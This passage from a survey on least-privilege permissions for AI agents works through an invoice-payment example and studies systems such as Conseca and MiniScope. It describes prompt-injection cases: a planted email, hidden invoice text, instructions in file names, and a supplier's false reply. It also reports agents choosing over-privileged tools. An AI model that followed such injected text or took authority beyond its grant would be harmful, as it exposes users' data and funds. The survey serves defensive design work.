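The company could keep payment authority inactive until day 21 and remove it after the last payment. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a system that does something similar for coding agents. In one example, the agent has access to one program file and its tests, and later asks for a second file that the task requires. PORTICO can grant this request because a rule already covers the file, and it withdraws the access when that part of the work ends. The agent can ask to use an existing rule but can't create one.

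As with activating roles, an agent shouldn't get more authority just by claiming to need it. The monitor also needs a reliable source for the current phase. For example, the clerk could start the payment phase herself after reviewing the matched invoices.

### How often the clerk must approve again

Suspending a grant after a change in the agent can create a lot of work for the user, who may stop reading the approval requests. The table compares rules for when she must approve a grant again.

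| Approval required | New supplier fact in memory | New model on day 12 | New tool on day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never during the session | no | no | no |
| Before every protected action | yes | yes | yes |
| After any change to the agent | yes | yes | yes |
| After a change to the list of tools | no | no | yes |
| After a change outside the envelope | no | yes | yes |

If the agent saves one fact after each of 200 invoices, a rule that suspends the grant after any change would do so 200 times. The envelope in the example would require only two new approvals. Zhang and Zhang reply to the objection by saying that the user has to act only when a change falls outside the envelope or the task needs something above the ceiling. Anumati similarly lets each service decide whether to ask again after any change or only after a new version. *Governable Individuals* (2026), a proposal for robots that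 keep learning, requires a signature only to widen a robot's boundary and audits everything else. A company that adopted this rule for software agents would interrupt its clerk less, but might let the new model start making payments on day 12 before anyone had reviewed it.

The reply makes the clerk's job harder at the start, because a ceiling that is too high offers little protection and one that is too low interrupts useful work. Zhang and Zhang give no general method for choosing the ceiling. They propose a first study to measure how often harmless changes suspend a grant and how often users have to approve again.

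Memory is especially difficult because an envelope that permits every new note saves the clerk the most work but also permits the kind of change that made agents less safe in the experiments. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent save simple facts, such as a supplier's usual invoice date, but require a review before it saves a general rule or a skill.

Software can do some of this reviewing. Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, which uses a model to check each skill when the agent saves it and tracks the results when the agent reuses it. In tests on one agent, this reduced harm in the final session from 21.3% of tasks to 4.0%, but it also reduced task completion from 53.3% to 40.7%. A second version, designed to preserve the useful parts of each skill, had a harm rate of 5.3% and a completion rate of 52.0%.

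Reviewing changes one at a time can still miss a harmful combination. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes research in which individually harmless experiences became harmful when an agent used them together. Zhang and Zhang call a related problem compositional drift and regard it as the main one their model leaves open. For example, an agent's envelope might permit it to add a software package and then edit a configuration file, but the two changes together might open a connection to the internet.

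They suggest that before each action the monitor estimate everything the agent could do, and refuse the action if any of it falls outside the ceiling. No program can work this out exactly for an agent that can run arbitrary code, so the monitor would have to overestimate and would sometimes refuse harmless actions. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't reveal that an agent had learned to skip the ledger check, if all its payments were still within the ceiling.

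## Deriving permissions from a task and its purpose

Someone has to choose the ceiling on a grant, just as someone has to write the roles, attribute rules and budgets in the earlier models. The clerk often starts with only a goal, such as "clear the invoice backlog", and the permissions the agent needs depend on how it does the job.

Suppose the backlog contains 120 invoices, 30 of which have no order number. The agent can't match those 30 with the ledger until it finds the numbers. Under Plan A, it searches the clerk's whole mailbox for the messages in which her colleagues placed the orders. Under Plan B, it writes to the suppliers and asks them. Both plans need to read the invoices folder and the ledger, and to prepare and release payments. Each also needs one permission that the other doesn't:

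- Plan A: {read the whole mailbox}
- Plan B: {send mail to suppliers}

Neither set of permissions contains the other, so neither plan clearly needs less access. Plan A exposes all the clerk's correspondence to the agent, and possibly to the model's hosting provider. Plan B blocks the agent from most of the mailbox but gives it a way to send information out. The company has to decide which risk concerns it more.

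### Tasks without a smallest grant

The same difficulty can arise even when the plan is fixed, because vendors bundle many operations into each permission. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, looked for such cases in the tables that Microsoft and Google publish of which permissions authorise which operations. If M(s) is the set of operations that permission s authorises, then a grant F authorises

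A(F) = the union of M(s) over every s in F

A task T is a set of operations. The grant is sufficient for T if it authorises every operation in T, that is, if T ⊆ A(F). A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant authorises a proper subset of A(F). A task has a single smallest grant only when all its minimal grants authorise the same operations.

Xu built tasks from groups of related operations in the tables. For Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, files and other services, between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks had several minimal grants that authorised different things. For Google, 3.2% did, probably because its permissions are narrower. These rates come from the tables and don't measure how often working agents run into the problem.

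One of Xu's examples is reading information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Two permissions are minimal for this task:

| Permission | Operations authorised | Services reached | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 27 | 61 |

A company that worries about an agent reading too widely would choose the first, and one that worries about damage would choose the second. A single privilege scale hides this choice. For example, Microsoft rates nearly all its permissions from 1 to 4, and for one task it gives level 4 to two permissions, one that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses where a program can request an operation) and one that reaches 355.

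Xu also asked six leading models to choose the grant with the least extra authority from a mix of minimal and larger grants. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but the one with the fewest operations in only 74.1%. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was better on at least one of Xu's four measures of risk and no worse on the others. A benchmark that checks only whether a grant is minimal would count almost all of these choices as correct. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

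### Choosing the plan before the permissions

Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should begin with the choice of plan. If G is the set of permissions the agent already has, it should look for a plan π that does the job well enough and satisfies

need(π) ⊆ G

It should ask for a wider grant or a more modest result only if no such plan exists. If the clerk has already let the agent write to suppliers, Plan B needs no new permissions. A system that takes Plan A as given and finds the smallest grant for it would ask for access to her whole mailbox, and Plan A would need every permission it requested.

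Agents don't reliably choose the least privileged tool that meets their needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites tests on 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The paper attributes this to systems that enforce permissions when the agent acts but don't show it the cost of a permission while it plans.

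The agent may also have to explore before it can compare plans. For example, it can't know that 30 invoices lack order numbers until it has read them. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first, then approving any extra permissions separately. Granting permissions in stages doesn't necessarily give the agent more permissions overall. In Xu's simulation of 23,448 workflows on Google services, choosing the narrowest permission at each step led to a minimal grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time.

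### Letting a model write the policy

If nobody has time to write a policy for every task, a language model could do it. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a system called Conseca that works this way. Its policy model reads the user's request, the tool documentation, example policies and any context the developer trusts. In the prototype, this context includes email addresses, file names and the date. The policy model never reads emails or tool results, so an attacker can't use them to change the policy.

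The policy states whether the agent may make each kind of call, what arguments the call may contain, and why. When a user named Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy lets it send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her workplace, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting mail. Ordinary software then checks every call against these rules. A developer can ask the user to approve the policy before the agent starts.

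The model uses its judgement only once, before the work begins, but everything afterwards depends on it. If the model misreads the request, the software will enforce the wrong policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that this approach assumes the policy generator is safe. Requests can also be ambiguous. "Clear the invoice backlog" could mean paying the invoices or deleting the emails. Surapani and colleagues raise a similar concern about PAuth, another system that derives permissions from the wording of a task, and add that a manipulated request could ask for more than the user intended.

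If the policy model never sees untrusted text, its policy also can't account for what the text contains. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email. In the backlog example, the model would have no information about the missing order numbers, so it might write a policy that allows neither Plan A nor Plan B.

Tsai and Bagdasarian compared Conseca with three simpler arrangements on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email. The figures are averages over five trials:

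| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| No changes to files or mail | 0.0 |

The researchers also planted an email asking for messages about urgent security problems to be forwarded. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This is encouraging, but the test used only one planted email and tasks that the researchers wrote, and both the agent and the policy writer ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024.

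The trusted context can also contain untrusted text. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that an email address is long enough to contain an instruction. A file name is too, so if the invoice agent saves attachments under the names that suppliers gave them, a supplier can insert text into the policy model's input.

Another approach uses a model's prediction of what a task needs only to set an upper limit on the agent's authority. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes this for coding agents. Before the agent has read any of the code or any tool output, software turns the prediction into a limit for the whole task, and any sub-agent's authority has to come from within that limit.

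### Computing permissions from a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, leave the planning to the agent and compute the permissions mathematically. The agent submits a list of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope uses each service's documentation to work out which permissions authorise which calls, then finds the cheapest set that covers the plan. Let xₛ be 1 if the set includes permission s and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

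Σ cost(s) · xₛ

on the condition that at least one chosen permission authorises each planned call. The cost of a permission is the number of operations it authorises. The user then decides whether to grant the result once, for the session, permanently or not at all.

Suppose the clerk's mail service offers three permissions:

| Permission | What it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read | reading mail | 20 |
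| Send | sending mail | 3 |
| Full | reading, sending and deleting mail | 50 |

Plan B involves reading and sending. Read and Send total 23, less than the 50 for Full, so MiniScope requests those two permissions from the clerk. If text hidden in an invoice leads the agent to add "delete this email" to its plan, the clerk gets a request for full access to her mail, because only Full covers deletion. Such a request during a payments job should make her suspicious. But if the text leads the agent to email the ledger to a stranger, she gets no request, because Send already covers it. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope doesn't stop attacks that stay within the permissions already granted.

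The model's judgement therefore affects the permissions through the plan, and MiniScope relies on the user to notice a bad plan. The cost function also reflects a judgement, but one that a person makes beforehand. Applied to the BigQuery example, MiniScope's cost function would select the permission with 286 operations, even though that permission can change more. Developers can substitute another cost function, but the clerk would still see only the selected permission unless the system also showed her the alternative.

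Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that received the same plans and chose permissions themselves. The tasks used ten real services, including Gmail and Slack, but a model wrote the users' requests. The three commercial models found the best set of permissions for 70–83% of requests, and the two open models for 20–34%. On tasks that spanned several services, the models' choices authorised 1.12 to 2.19 times as many operations as the solver's. The solver added only 1–6% to the running time. There seems little reason to ask a model for the best set, since it can be calculated once the criterion for "best" is fixed.

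People make the same mistake when they configure products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was described in the product as read-only, but it requested permissions for 50 operations when its tools needed only 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting mail.

### Purpose as an attribute

A permission to read a supplier's phone number doesn't limit what the reader may do with the number. Byun and Li developed purpose-based access control in the 2000s to protect privacy in databases, where a customer might let a company use her address for delivery but not for advertising. Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones, and each request has a purpose. The purposes form a tree, with general ones above specific ones.

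Suppose the purpose "accounts" has two purposes below it, "invoice payment" and "supplier rating". The company allows the use of a supplier's contact details for accounts but prohibits their use for supplier rating. A request passes only if its purpose meets two conditions. The purpose must be an allowed one or lie below an allowed one, and it must not be a prohibited one or lie above or below a prohibited one.

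| Purpose of the request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice payment | allow | it lies below "accounts" |
| Supplier rating | refuse | the company has prohibited it |
| Accounts | refuse | it includes supplier rating |

In Byun and Li's model, the user states her purpose and the system checks, without a language model, whether her role entitles her to claim it. With an agent, the purpose should come from the clerk's grant rather than from the agent, as should any attribute that an attacker could influence.

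A purpose that covers the whole session is fairly broad, however. "Invoice payment" fits both looking up a phone number to query an invoice and looking it up because of an instruction in a forged invoice. To tell these apart, the system has to judge the intent behind each step, usually with a model. Zhou and Zhang describe one such system, Task Shield, which checks whether a step contributes to the user's task. They treat the check as a test of relevance that does not itself grant authority. Noyan proposes a similar compromise for companies in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, where roles set the maximum permissions, a classifier narrows them to suit the task, and fixed rules ban certain combinations.

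### What people do with approval requests

Most of these methods require the user to approve something, and products differ in how often. When Zhu and colleagues compared products in 2025, Claude required approval before every call to a custom tool server. OpenAI's Codex required it only before riskier actions, such as using the network. Connectors for services such as Gmail required it once, during setup. Requiring approval for every call gives the user the most chances to catch a mistake, but the constant interruptions may lead her to stop reading the requests, a problem researchers call approval fatigue.

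Grouping operations into permissions reduces the number of confirmation prompts. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of a person's Gmail requests with several kinds of user, and MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of the requests. A simulated security-conscious user got about four times as many prompts when each operation needed its own permission. The simulation did not account for users getting tired of the prompts.

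For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 participants in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by deciding what data it could share with various tools. Each participant answered 20 permission questions, and in five of them the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

Participants usually agreed to share necessary data. Even for a banking tool, they agreed about 75% of the time, though two thirds of those approvals were for one occasion only. Only 3.0% of participants never shared data that the task didn't require. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they correctly judged that it wasn't. They were more careful with sensitive details such as passport information, and sometimes withheld data that the task needed.

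The participants had just answered questions about privacy and read a warning that the assistant might ask for too much, so people at work may be less careful than they were. But sharing data with an imaginary assistant carries no risk, which may have made the participants less careful too. The study took about 18 minutes, which is too short to measure how weeks of prompts affect someone's attention. Wu and colleagues base their concern about fatigue on earlier systems such as phones, where people often granted too many permissions because they were tired, confused or misled by the interface.

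These results give little reason to rely on the clerk as the last defence. MiniScope assumes that users make legitimate decisions about permissions. If the clerk spotted needless requests but still approved 38% of them, 100 such requests would give the agent 38 permissions she knew it didn't need.

#### Predicting the answer

Wu and colleagues propose predicting the user's decision instead of asking. Their system gives a language model some of the user's past decisions and combines the model's prediction with the choices of similar users. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and its high-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate. With no history for a user, accuracy was 66.9%, and adding past decisions from one to four tasks raised it by 10.8%.

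At 85.1% accuracy, about 30 of 200 predictions would differ from what the clerk would have chosen. The model's judgement replaces her approval, so each wrong "yes" immediately gives the agent access. Even an accurate prediction can be a bad decision, because a system that learns from what people allow can learn to over-share as they do. The study covered only data sharing. Predicting that the clerk would approve a payment seems riskier, because she can't get the money back by changing a setting.

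#### Asking less often

A safer way to reduce fatigue is to ask fewer and better questions. Zhou and Zhang suggest combining related calls into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. The request should state what additional access it would give and whether a less intrusive option exists. For Plan B, instead of approving 30 emails, the clerk could approve one request to ask 30 named suppliers for their order numbers, with the message text attached. Zhou and Zhang also describe Janus, which applies the user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user.

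Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege. They want tests to report wrongly refused actions and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented. If tests counted only prevented attacks, a system that stopped every attack by asking the clerk about every action would score very well, despite the burden on the clerk.

### Explicit rules or contextual judgement

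Researchers disagree about how much a model should decide when permissions are derived from a task. Zhou and Zhang want authority to stay explicit, so a supplier directory can determine which address the agent writes to but can't add a recipient. The clerk can authorise some flexibility in advance, for example by letting the agent follow instructions on her manager's task list that involve only certain actions.

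Supporters of this view argue that software gives the same answer each time, that an auditor can read the rule, and that a persuasive email can't change it. They accept that the approach has limits. Sharma and Grossman write that access control can keep an agent's actions within its permissions but can't ensure that the agent takes the correct action.

Li and colleagues argue that this is not enough. Their vision paper proposes Agent Access Control, which would consider the relationship between the people involved, the setting, the intent behind the request, and legal and cultural norms. It includes a reasoning engine that redacts or summarises information instead of refusing to share it. The same request can be appropriate in a board meeting and inappropriate in a private conversation, which a fixed rule to allow or deny can't easily capture. Tsai and Bagdasarian make a similar point about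 deleting an email, which may be right or wrong depending on its content and the user's goal, so nobody can write a rule in advance for every such case.

The examples from Li and colleagues concern disclosing information, where an agent can give a partial answer. An agent can't usefully make a payment with vaguer details. Li and colleagues also admit that their approach needs new policy languages and better benchmarks.

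The two sides partly agree. Li and colleagues want their engine to combine a model's understanding of language with formal rules, and they keep it separate from the agent's main model because they don't trust that model to enforce its own limits. Conseca uses a model to write the policy and ordinary software to enforce it. Zhou and Zhang accept that context should inform decisions. The two sides disagree mainly over whether a model's judgement may give an agent authority that nobody explicitly granted.

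Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends managed identities and role-based permissions, and Microsoft sells products that manage them. Tsai and Bagdasarian work at Google, which sells models that could write policies. These commercial interests are a reason to want independent tests of both recommendations, though they don't make either one wrong.

#### A permitted payment that nobody wants

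Suppose a supplier delivers a pump and sends a genuine invoice for $7,400. The pump leaks, so the clerk emails the supplier to say that the company won't pay until it receives a replacement. She doesn't update the ledger, where the order is still open. The account number is correct, the amount is below $10,000, and her grant is in force, so the payment rule from the section on attributes allows the agent to pay. Most of the methods in this section would probably allow it too:

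| Method | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca | allow | the model wrote the policy without reading the clerk's email |
| MiniScope | allow | the permission to pay suppliers covers this payment |
| Predicted preferences | allow | the clerk has approved similar payments before |
| Purpose-based access control | allow | the purpose is invoice payment |
| A model that reads the correspondence before each payment | possibly hold | it may connect the clerk's email with the invoice |

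The company could add a "disputed" field to the ledger and an explicit rule that blocks payment while the field is set. This works whenever the clerk remembers to set it, but the company would also have to anticipate the other reasons for not paying a valid invoice, such as a supplier that is about to go bankrupt or a shortage of cash before payday.

The model that reads the correspondence doesn't need a rule for each reason, which is the strength of the contextual view. But the correspondence includes the supplier's messages, and if the supplier falsely replies that the replacement arrived yesterday, the model may treat the dispute as settled. If the model's judgement can authorise payments, the false reply gets the supplier paid, and a more persuasive supplier might also get a payment over the $10,000 limit.

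The company can avoid this by using the model's judgement only to restrict the agent, as with sensitivity labels, so that the model can hold a payment but never approve one that the rules forbid. Holding payments makes more work for the clerk. If the model wrongly held 5% of 200 valid invoices, she would have ten more to check, but she could read those ten far more carefully than all 200.
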